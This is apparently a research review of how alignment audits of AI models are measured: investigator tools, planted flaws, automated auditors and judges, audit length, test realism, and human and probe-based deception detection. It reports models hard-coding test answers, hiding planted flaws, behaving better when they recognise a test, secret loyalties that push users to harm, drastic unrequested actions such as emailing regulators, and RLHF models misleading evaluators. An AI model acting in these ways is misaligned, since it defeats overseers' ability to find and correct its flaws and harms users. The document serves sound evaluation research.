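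Investigators often underuse their tools. They ignored text completion in most of the runs that offered it, and often tried other tools only five to ten times before going back to chat. Batched text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but investigators who had to write their own prompts for the technique found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When investigators used prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

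Tools can also distract or mislead an investigator. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of these runs, the investigator used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators with chat alone almost never raised. With honesty steering, targets often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed the false lead.

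Investigators can misinterpret good evidence. One target hard-codes the expected answers to pass the tests for an impossible problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Investigators also misidentified the model that grows more enthusiastic as a chat goes on. The Petri summaries described this change directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

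A tool may not have helped even if the investigator used it. To show that it did, the evaluator would need to compare runs with and without the tool on a model with a known flaw.

### The best tool depends on how the target learned its flaw

Averaged across the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of audits of the conversation-trained models with the stronger training. The ranking of the tools also varied between groups of models. Batched text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups. Since its overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equal in size, it must have averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

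The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the target model was trained. On document-trained models with the weaker training, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

A detection rate measured on a positive control is hard to apply to a new model. Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because it gets them to produce text like their training documents. It might not reveal a flaw that arose during a commercial model's ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of their training methods comes closest to future frontier models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

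They also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may slightly inflate the results. One of the 12 was the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, which investigators with the sparse autoencoder identified in half their runs. Batched text completion and batched prefilling worked better on that model, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

AuditBench varies the investigator's tools but keeps prior knowledge fixed. Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied that knowledge in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action on the politician's behalf, and otherwise act as normal assistants. All three showed this behavior in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions for it, so there was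 a flaw for auditors to find.

The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At each level, the researchers gave the models fixed sets of prompts using five black-box techniques and collected 30 answers per model with each technique. A judge model flagged suspicious answers, and a person checked every flag. The table combines the five techniques, for a total of 150 answers per model at each level. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

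| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus when the loyalty becomes active | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus whom it favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5 | Both when it becomes active and whom it favours | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

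At level 4, the rates for single techniques ranged from 0% to 17%. The highest was for simply questioning the 7B model, which revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers. The rates at the first three levels were all zero, but detection may still have been possible, since a low rate can easily produce no hits in a sample of this size. Still, an auditor who ran these tests without knowing the politician's name would have reported a null result on all three models.

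Auditors benefited from knowing the politician's name but not from knowing the circumstances, possibly because of how Lamerton and Roger defined a detection. To count, an answer had to identify the politician, the right sort of user and the harmful encouragement, and an auditor who put the name in the question had already supplied the first. The untrained models scored zero, which suggests that naming the politician didn't create false alarms, at least after the human check. Across the study, that check confirmed only 71 of the 106 answers that the judge had flagged. Models under hostile questioning often invent hidden loyalties they were never given.

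The researchers also used Petri to hold longer conversations, with 20 audits per model at each level. These did not expose the loyalty at the first three levels either. At level 5, the auditor played an angry supporter of the politician, willing to take extreme action. Human annotators then saw apparently loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits of the three loyal models, from smallest to largest, but also in 70% of audits of the smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty. With full knowledge, the auditor could write prompts so leading that a model without the loyalty appeared loyal more often than the models that had it.

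One remedy is to repeat the test with other names. Using fixed prompts at full knowledge, Lamerton and Roger got verified signs of loyalty from the 7B model in 18% of answers about the right politician and 4% to 8% of answers about each of four others. An auditor can therefore check a specific suspicion, but forming one takes more work. With 50 possible politicians and ten possible triggers, for example, running 20 audits of each combination would take 10,000 audits. The study covers only one loyalty in one family of fairly small models, and white-box tools might do better, but it shows how much a detection rate can depend on a single fact given to the auditor.

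Such hints are easy to overlook when a study uses an auditor built for another study. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the AuditBench investigator to look for hidden preferences, with 30 sessions per model. A session succeeded only if the final report named the preference itself, such as a liking for owls. The investigator's instructions told it to look for some kind of preference, but did not give the topic or even a nearby category such as animals. *Distill to Detect* discloses this hint; otherwise, a reader might assume that the investigator started with no idea what sort of flaw to look for.

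### Combining many investigations

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that played the earlier game by Marks and colleagues, in which human teams had searched for a model's hidden objective. The agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use white-box interpretability tools, which help make sense of a model's internal activity. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, and the agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings.

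In the research sabotage game, the figures for combined reports assumed that somebody could pick out the right guesses. Here, an agent combined the investigations as part of the audit, so the 42% is closer to what an evaluator could achieve in practice. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, and the outer agent always recognised a correct answer, an audit with four investigations would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and one with ten would succeed 75% of the time. So if "many" meant ten or more, probably either the investigations were making the same mistakes or the outer agent was discarding some correct answers.

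Both rates describe the same agent on the same target, but Anthropic's short announcement gives only one of them: "our agent wins 42% of the time". A reader could easily mistake that for the chance that one investigation succeeds. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than they would be on a new target.

Auditors can also lose evidence when they combine results. Treutlein and colleagues' automated agent failed to expose two of the three saboteurs, which they attributed to the way it combined its transcripts. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports left it out. The average scores did not reveal the sabotage either, probably because the benign models also misbehaved erratically. All three saboteurs would have stood out on scores alone if compared with the released version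 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less.

Besides the number of audits, readers of a combined result therefore need to know whether the evaluator averaged the scores, took the worst cases or had a person read them, and which model served as the comparison.

### A new white-box tool

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduce a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. They start with two copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation *h* into a written explanation, and the other reconstructs the activation as *ĥ* from that explanation alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The idea is that an explanation must contain much of the information in the activation if the second copy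 can rebuild the activation from it.

This formula does not require the explanation to be true, and some explanations contain false details, such as a reference to a king who does not appear in the text the target was reading. The general theme is usually right, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the tool on a model much like the one in the earlier game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the target's training data either way. This is a real improvement, since earlier successes with white-box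 tools had relied on tracing the behaviour back to the training data, but the auditor with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time.

A tool's name does not fully describe it, because two evaluators with "a natural language autoencoder" might have tools of quite different quality. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested these autoencoders on auditing tasks, such as working out whether a hint had misled a model. Performance on every task improved early in the autoencoder's training, but longer training made some results worse.

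### Do ten guesses and planted flaws distort the results?

Allowing the investigator up to ten guesses per run raises the AuditBench success rates, especially because the instructions encourage it to submit close to ten if the evidence supports them, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong ones. If every run used all ten guesses and at most one was right, about one guess in 28 would be correct with chat alone and one in 17 with the best tool. A developer with such a report on a new model would have many false leads to check.

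It is less clear how many successes come from luck. An investigator could guess that a chatbot flatters its users without noticing anything unusual, so the rates for common behaviours are the least reliable. Lucky guesses are much less likely for narrow behaviours, such as the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, which the investigator rarely found using chat alone, even with ten guesses. One could measure the effect of luck by scoring only the investigator's top guess, and by having it audit the original Llama and comparing its ten guesses with all 14 behaviours. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than the rates themselves, because every configuration had the same number of guesses.

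The planted flaws raise more serious doubts. The investigator knows that each target has one, so it never has to decide whether a model is sound, and its success rate on these 56 targets doesn't measure false positives. It also gets no credit for finding a real problem that nobody planted, and would fail the audit if it reported only that. Sheshadri and colleagues found such a problem when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts. In 20.3% of them, the target had gone on to invent the user's next message. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against confession. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

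Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, which would help an auditor with white-box tools. But the AuditBench targets were also trained not to confess, whereas a model with a natural flaw might admit to it.

The best evidence on natural behaviours comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, then edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. This gave the researchers testable causes without planting any flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some copies saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle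 (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted flaws, but here none improved on reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

The task was to explain a behaviour that was already visible, whereas auditors usually have to find hidden ones. The behaviours were also simpler than those investigated in system cards. So the tools may still be useful in audits, but a gain measured on planted flaws is weak evidence that they will help with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues add that most system-card case studies include no comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. Without that comparison, readers generally cannot tell how much of a finding came from the white-box tool.

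## Automated auditors of different strength and conversations of different length

The AuditBench experiments compared tools using the same small model for every investigation. Evaluators also choose how strong an auditor to use and how long its conversations can be, and both choices can change the scores.

### Target, auditor and judge

Petri, the open-source tool that Slater and colleagues used, divides an audit among a target model, an auditor and a judge. Developers report its findings in their system cards. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how a Petri audit runs:

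1. The operator gives the auditor a seed instruction, which describes what to test. One might ask whether the target will resist being shut down.
2. The auditor invents a setting and plays everyone in it except the target. If the target tries to use a tool, for example to read a file, the auditor makes up the result.
3. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which starts a new branch.
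4. When the auditor stops or runs out of turns, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions. One of them, "concerning", is an overall rating of how worrying the target's behaviour was.

### How much of a score comes from each model

Gautam and colleagues measured how much the target, auditor and judge each contribute to a score by using Qwen3.5 models of different sizes in their own tool, SimpleAudit. The targets had 4, 9 or 35 billion parameters, and each came in an ordinary version and one that no longer refused harmful requests. The auditors and judges were at least as large as the target and had up to 122 billion parameters. The researchers ran every combination ten times, then fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from which models served as target, auditor and judge.

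They reported the results as partial eta-squared, which for a factor *f* is

η²ₚ(*f*) = SS*f* / (SS*f* + SSres)

Here SS*f* (a sum of squares) is the variation in scores that the factor explains once the other two are in the model, and SSres is the variation that none of them explains. Suppose the target explains 60 units of variation, the auditor 20 and the judge 10, with 10 left over. The target's partial eta-squared is 60/70, or 0.86, the auditor's is 20/30, or 0.67, and the judge's is 10/20, or 0.50. These add up to about 2 because each denominator leaves out the variation explained by the other two factors. The target explains only 60% of all the variation, although its partial eta-squared is 0.86.

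| Models included | Target | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models only | 0.52 (0.41–0.62) | 0.28 (0.21–0.39) | 0.25 (0.18–0.34) |
| GPT-5 added as auditor and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Qwen models only, ordinary targets only | 0.86 (0.81–0.90) | 0.73 (0.65–0.81) | 0.69 (0.57–0.78) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. In the first row, the intervals for auditor and judge overlap so much that we can't tell which matters more.

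Working backwards from the first row, we can attribute roughly 38% of the total variation to the target, 14% to the auditor and 12% to the judge, leaving 36% unexplained. Including GPT-5 raises the auditor's share to about 24% and lowers the target's to 31%. The target is the largest factor in both cases, but it accounts for less than half of the variation.

### Why changing the judge matters less than changing the auditor

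Gautam and colleagues argue that capable judges disagree mostly by scoring all models higher or lower by a similar amount, so their differences largely cancel when one compares models under the same judge. For example, if one judge scores two models at 60 and 40 out of 100, where higher is safer, and a stricter judge scores both ten points lower, the gap between the models is still 20 points.

Their evidence comes from different judges grading the same transcripts. The judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters were usually within one step of GPT-5 on a five-step severity scale. They gave a mild or passing grade to about 10% of the cases that GPT-5 had graded as severe, and GPT-5 did the same to 4% when it graded the transcripts again. But the researchers did not measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels, and the argument fails for weak judges. The smallest judge downgraded 44%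 of the severe cases, an error that does not cancel because it helps whichever model has more severe failures.

A stronger auditor shifts some targets' scores more than others. When GPT-5 was the auditor, all the ordinary targets received nearly the same low score. A stronger auditor also made it harder to tell the ordinary targets from the ones that never refused. With a 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing the 35-billion auditor with the 122-billion one lowered AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest targets. The targets that never refused were already near the bottom of the scale, so only the ordinary ones had room to fall.

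So the best auditor for finding failures can be a poor one for comparing models. Gautam and colleagues recommend an auditor that roughly matches the targets in ability. That is sensible for choosing between two models, but a team that wants to know whether a model can fail at all should probably use the strongest auditor it can get.

The evidence for this difference between auditors and judges comes from the shrinking gaps between targets, not from the partial eta-squared values. The statistical model behind those values gives each auditor a single effect that applies equally to every target, and that effect would cancel in a comparison between targets, just as a strict judge's does. A statistical model with a separate term for each pairing of auditor and target would measure the problem directly.

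The answer also depends on the score. Gautam and colleagues ran the same tests on Petri, which has 38 scoring dimensions by default. For "concerning", the target's partial eta-squared was 0.20, and neither the auditor's nor the judge's exceeded 0.16. For "admirable", the judge's value was 0.26 and the target's 0.20, with overlapping intervals. A third dimension, for unprompted bizarre behaviour, depended heavily on the target but could not distinguish between the two versions of the medium or large targets. It apparently measured capability rather than safety.

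An auditor's size is a poor guide to its strength. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, needed a cheap substitute for GPT-5, so they tried five open models as auditors on three targets with planted biases. A judge marked how well each auditor's report described the bias, from 1 to 5. The marks for Gemma 4 31B were closest to GPT-5's, with a mean squared difference of 0.16. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twice as large, the figure was 3.63, a typical gap of nearly two marks. Llama also got the same mark on all three targets, so its marks could not be used to tell which bias was harder to find. Three targets is a tiny sample, and an auditor can agree with GPT-5 and still be wrong, but readers would learn very little about an auditor's strength from a report that gave only its size.

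### Ten turns and thirty

*Alignment Forecasting* shows an apparent effect of conversation length. It tested whether removing suspicious examples from training data makes a model safer. The researchers used a filter to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on the full set and another on the remaining 756. GPT-5.5 then audited both copies through Petri and judged the results. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the average "concerning" score above the original GPT-4.1's score.

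| Training data | Up to 30 turns | Up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 conversations | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| The 756 left after filtering | +0.09 | +0.31 |

The filter looks slightly helpful in 30-turn audits and slightly harmful in 10-turn audits. If evaluators ran only one length, their choice of length might determine whether they recommended the filter.

The evidence for either recommendation would be weak. At 30 turns the filtered copy scored 0.04 points lower than the unfiltered one on a ten-point scale, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero after allowing for clustering. The filtered copy's 0.09-point increase over the original model also has a 95% interval that includes zero, from −0.20 to 0.40. The 10-turn results have no published intervals, and the audits did not cover the different versions evenly. The researchers describe the shorter audits as showing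 no benefit and do not claim a reversal.

The 30-turn audits did not establish that the filter works, so the 10-turn audits had no finding to overturn. The researchers suggest that a short conversation may not put enough pressure on a model to bring out what it learned in training. But both copies showed larger increases in the short audits than in the long ones, the opposite of what one would expect if that were the main reason. The uneven coverage or noise might explain this. Testing whether length matters would require running the same seed instructions at both lengths for every version and putting an interval on the change in the gap.

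### Thirty turns and 235

Ahlqvist and colleagues varied audit length much more while keeping the targets the same. In the short audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to 30 turns as the auditor and could not go back and start a new branch. In the long audits, it had 235 turns, could branch freely and could not stop early. It typically produced eight or nine branches for the two Claude targets and five for GPT-5.5. The next table compares the short audits with the most concerning branch of each long audit, excluding branches that strayed much further from the seed instruction than the first branch did. Scores in this table run from 0 to 1.

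| Target | 30 turns, one branch | 235 turns, most concerning branch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The scores rise for all three targets, but we can't attribute the whole increase to longer conversations. Picking the worst (highest-scoring) of several branches raises the score even when extra turns make no difference. If branch scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest of eight would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Scoring a branch chosen in advance, such as the first, would avoid this effect.

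The auditor also spent some of the extra turns on things other than its seed instruction. The judges rated how closely each branch followed that instruction, again from 0 to 1. First branches averaged between 0.85 and 0.88, but from the fourth branch onwards the average was about 0.43 to 0.52. Some later branches were incomplete, and in others the auditor seemed to treat the job as done and try something new. This may be useful for discovering unexpected problems, but it means a 235-turn audit is not equivalent to eight times as much 30-turn testing.

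### Turns allowed and turns used

A turn limit sets the maximum length of an audit, but the actual length can be much shorter, as Wang and colleagues show. They audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to have one of three biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The auditor first saw ten of the target's answers. It then had 15 turns to question the target and was urged to use most or all of them.

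With black-box access, it used 3.4 turns on average. The longest audit took 14, so none reached the limit.

If each turn had a 10% chance of exposing a flaw, the formula for independent effort from the first section would give a 79% chance of exposing it within 15 turns, but only about a 30% chance within 3.4 turns. A reader who saw "15 turns" beside a null result would therefore think the audit much more thorough than it was. The automated messages in AuditBench avoided this problem by making the auditor continue, although that doesn't guarantee that it does anything useful.

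The number of turns an auditor uses does not measure the quality of its audit either. Wang and colleagues' auditor used the most turns on the age bias (4.1 on average), which it was worst at identifying, and the fewest on the race bias (3.1), which it was best at identifying. The models with the race bias gave the patient's race as a reason in 79% of their biased answers, while those with the age bias mentioned age in 9%. An auditor can stop early because the answer is obvious or continue because it is stuck. Spending on experiments in the research sabotage game was hard to interpret for the same reason.

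A report should give the budget allowed, the distribution of how much the auditor used, and whether each audit ended because the auditor stopped or because it reached the limit. It should also give these figures separately for null results, because an auditor that stops after three turns with nothing may have given up, while one that stops that early with a well-supported finding has been efficient. To measure the value of extra turns, an evaluator would have to randomly assign different minimum numbers of turns to audits and compare the results.

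### Effort spent on making tests realistic

Evaluators can also use their budget to make a test harder to recognise. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. A Petri auditor has to invent the test's files and tools, and these can reveal that it is a test.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and program code to work from. They measured the effect with a realism win rate. A judge model sees an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and picks which one is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so it would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart.

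In each of five situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program but could not pass one of the tests honestly. The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the model's cheating rate did not change significantly.

In this case, a better tool did not change the conclusion, which now deserves somewhat more confidence. A critic of the original audits could have said that Sonnet 4.5 behaved as it did only because it recognised the test, and that objection is now weaker.

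This result should not be given too much weight, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change. With 50 audits in each condition, if about half involved cheating, the 95% interval on the difference between two conditions would be about 20 percentage points either way, even without clustering. The judge also still recognised the audit about two times in three, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheats more often, the more realistic audits produced slightly more cheating, but the error bars were large.

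Some tests remain unconvincing whatever materials the auditor has. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewrite raised it only to 19.3%. A stronger auditor can still make the setting more convincing. On a set of harmless coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

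Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism can raise some models' scores and lower others'. Their auditor drafted four versions of each message. A copy of the target criticised the drafts, the auditor revised them, and the copy picked the most realistic one. This method raised the realism win rate for all four targets, from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The "concerning" scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

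The choice of auditor could change a comparison between models, because it can raise one model's score and lower another's. On the 50 seed instructions also used for the long audits, GPT-5.5 scored 0.25 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.23 with ordinary Petri. With the realistic auditor, Sonnet 4.6 rose to 0.35 while GPT-5.5 fell. An evaluator using ordinary Petri would have called the two models about equally worrying, while one using the realistic version would have called Sonnet 4.6 worse.

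The realistic audits also tested somewhat different behaviour. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. It took these steps when someone bluntly ordered it to stand down and it had no one else to turn to. The realistic audits were gentler and usually gave it someone to contact, so it raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 more often refused openly harmful requests, but went along when the auditor placed the same kind of harm inside routine work.

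The auditor followed its seed instructions less closely when it was trying to be realistic, especially with GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's score also fell in the audits that stayed on topic, so this does not explain the fall. Nobody had checked the "concerning" scores against human ratings, so the size of these shifts is less certain than their direction.

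## Deception detection by people and by probes

Psychologists have run a simpler version of the auditing game for decades. Some participants lie or tell the truth, others judge which they are doing, and the experimenter knows the answers. These experiments are the longest-running source of evidence on how much an evaluator's skill matters when the signs of deception are faint.

### What 24,483 judges could do

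*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements by strangers. The judges worked in real time, with no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they leaned towards believing people.

The average gap in apparent honesty between truths and lies was 0.24 standard deviations. If apparent honesty follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57.

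In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). So groups of judges differed mostly in how readily they called something a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

Expertise made almost no difference. In 19 of the studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements. The experts were people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as detectives, judges and customs officers. They scored 0.025 standard deviations lower than the non-experts, with a 95% interval from −0.105 to 0.055, so any advantage from expertise is probably small. This is much stronger evidence about skill than the research sabotage game could provide. But the experts were classified by job rather than measured ability. The judges also had only a brief encounter with each speaker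 and could not check a story against other evidence, so the comparison tests expertise only when people have almost no time or tools.

Access to the speaker mattered a little more. In experiments that tested this directly, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Across studies, average accuracy was 50.5% for judges who saw video without sound and 54.0% for those who also heard the speaker.

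### Are some people exceptionally good?

A few people could be much better at detecting lies than the 54% average. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed in 2004 to have found some, whom they called wizards. To qualify, a person had to score at least 80% on two of three tests, on which most people score close to 50%. Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, replied that chance could produce such scores if enough people took the tests and the researchers then selected the top scorers.

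If each test has ten statements and everybody guesses, the chance of getting at least eight right is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%, and the chance of doing that on at least two of three tests is about 0.9%. Among 10,000 guessers, about 86 would qualify as wizards. On a fresh test, only about five of those 86 would get eight or more right again. Someone who can judge 80% of statements correctly would score that high about 68% of the time.

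Chance may not fully explain the wizards, though. If everyone had been guessing, college students should have qualified as often as anyone else, but the search found no wizards among thousands of them. This supports O'Sullivan and Ekman, provided the students took the same tests under the same conditions.

In 2008, Charles Bond and DePaulo published an analysis of how individuals differ in detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual score they found was about 75%, no higher than the best score expected from guessing. Most people scored close to the 54% average.

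The best evidence that some people are expert lie detectors comes from Gary Bond's *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008). He tested students and law enforcement staff on videotaped statements by paroled felons, then retested the best performers. Two correctional officers scored over 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second. They are unlikely to have done so well twice by luck, so they probably had real skill. That skill may not extend beyond the kind of people they met at work, and two officers are too few to show how common it is.

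The same problem arises whenever someone chooses an evaluator by past results. A laboratory that tries a dozen auditing models on the same targets and keeps the top scorer has partly selected for luck. To show that the chosen auditor is skilled, the laboratory needs to test it on new cases with known answers.

### When a fact is worth more than skill

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond concluded from four meta-analyses that people are poor at spotting lies mainly because the signs of lying are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong signs. People mostly rely on signs that do go with lying, but those signs barely separate liars from truth-tellers.

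If so, extra skill gives a judge little advantage on the same clip, and extra information should help more. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) told some judges what incentive each speaker had to lie, and these judges were right almost every time. The researchers had designed the incentive to predict lying, and incentives outside a laboratory are rarely so informative. Still, knowing the incentive improved these judges' accuracy more than a career in law enforcement improved the experts'. Knowing the politician's name had a similar effect in Lamerton and Roger's audits of secretly loyal models.

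### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

A further difficulty in judging an AI model's answers is that developers often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model receives a reward for outputs that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch.

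The study trained two models that were small even by the standards of the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

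| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the last column a false-positive rate because it measures how often evaluators mark incorrect outputs as correct. For someone looking for errors, it is the share of errors they miss. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the models became hardly any more accurate. The evaluators did not put in less effort, as they used the full three minutes for both versions of the passage model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

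The experiment varied the model but kept the evaluators' experience and time the same, so it can't show whether experts, or evaluators with an extra hour, would have caught more. The time limit was probably a severe handicap, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. People can get these questions right, since the answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, but those groups didn't see a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

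The result for programs also depends on the evaluators' habits. People in a pilot study wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. An evaluator who wrote harder tests might have caught many of the errors. A model trained on approval from one kind of evaluator may be especially good at getting past that kind of evaluator.

Later evidence has not settled how much the time limit mattered. Auditors in the research sabotage game did little better than chance even with 90 minutes, but their task was much harder.

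### The same detector against different liars

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues kept the detector fixed and varied who was trying to fool it. The detector was a text classifier trained on true stories from people's lives and on stories that others had made up from a summary. It had an AUROC of 0.86 on stories it had not seen.

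People recruited online and the language model Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories to change the detector's verdict without changing the meaning. They had up to ten attempts at each story and received the detector's rating after each attempt.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True stories that passed as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Invented stories that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Detector's AUROC afterwards | 0.59 | 0.77 |

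People lowered the detector's AUROC more than Llama did, but the detector would be much less useful for catching lies against Llama, because it caught only 9% of the invented stories that Llama had rewritten. Llama's rewriting made invented stories score as much more truthful, while true stories still scored as true. Most true stories still ranked above most invented ones, so AUROC stayed fairly high, but nearly all the invented stories crossed the threshold for being classified as true.

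Some of that success came from paraphrasing alone. When the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase, with no mention of lies, 35.4% of invented stories passed as true, compared with 53.8% on its first attempt when asked to fool the detector. The comparison between people and Llama is also not quite even, because Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama as the best of three models at the task and dropped the 70 human rewrites that raters found least faithful to the original story, but none of Llama's. The invented stories were also written on request, and may differ from lies that people hope to get away with.

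The researchers chose their sample size with unusual care. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They wanted to know whether the gap between people and Llama depended on the direction of the rewriting. From a pilot of 386 rewriting sessions, they estimated the size of this effect and how much results varied between stories and topics. They then simulated 1,000 datasets at each candidate sample size and counted how often their test detected the effect.

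With the same mix of stories as in the pilot, 304 sessions gave a statistical power of 0.76, 456 gave 0.93 and 608 gave 0.97. If the real effect were half as large as in the pilot, a power of 0.8 would have required 1,216 sessions. The study had 660 sessions, of which 501 remained after exclusions. That was more than enough to detect the very large effect it found. The power calculation covered only this comparison, and a study of how well people or programs detect lies would need its own.

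### How a probe reaches a verdict

A probe classifies a model's activations instead of its text. Wen and colleagues started from a simple recipe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). It needs only two short texts, in which somebody asks an AI whether it is helpful. In one the AI answers no, and in the other it answers yes. The researchers record the target model's activations *a* for each text and subtract one from the other:

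*w* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

The probe's score for a new output *x* is *w* · *a*(*x*), which measures how far the activations point in the direction of *w*. Other probes learn the direction from many examples of honest and dishonest text, but use it in much the same way.

The evaluator also needs a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. They can choose one by running the probe on control data, a set of outputs they have good reason to think are honest, and finding the score that only 1% of those outputs exceed. This gives a false-positive rate of 1% on the control data. The set needs to have many more than 100 outputs, because with only 100 the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores.

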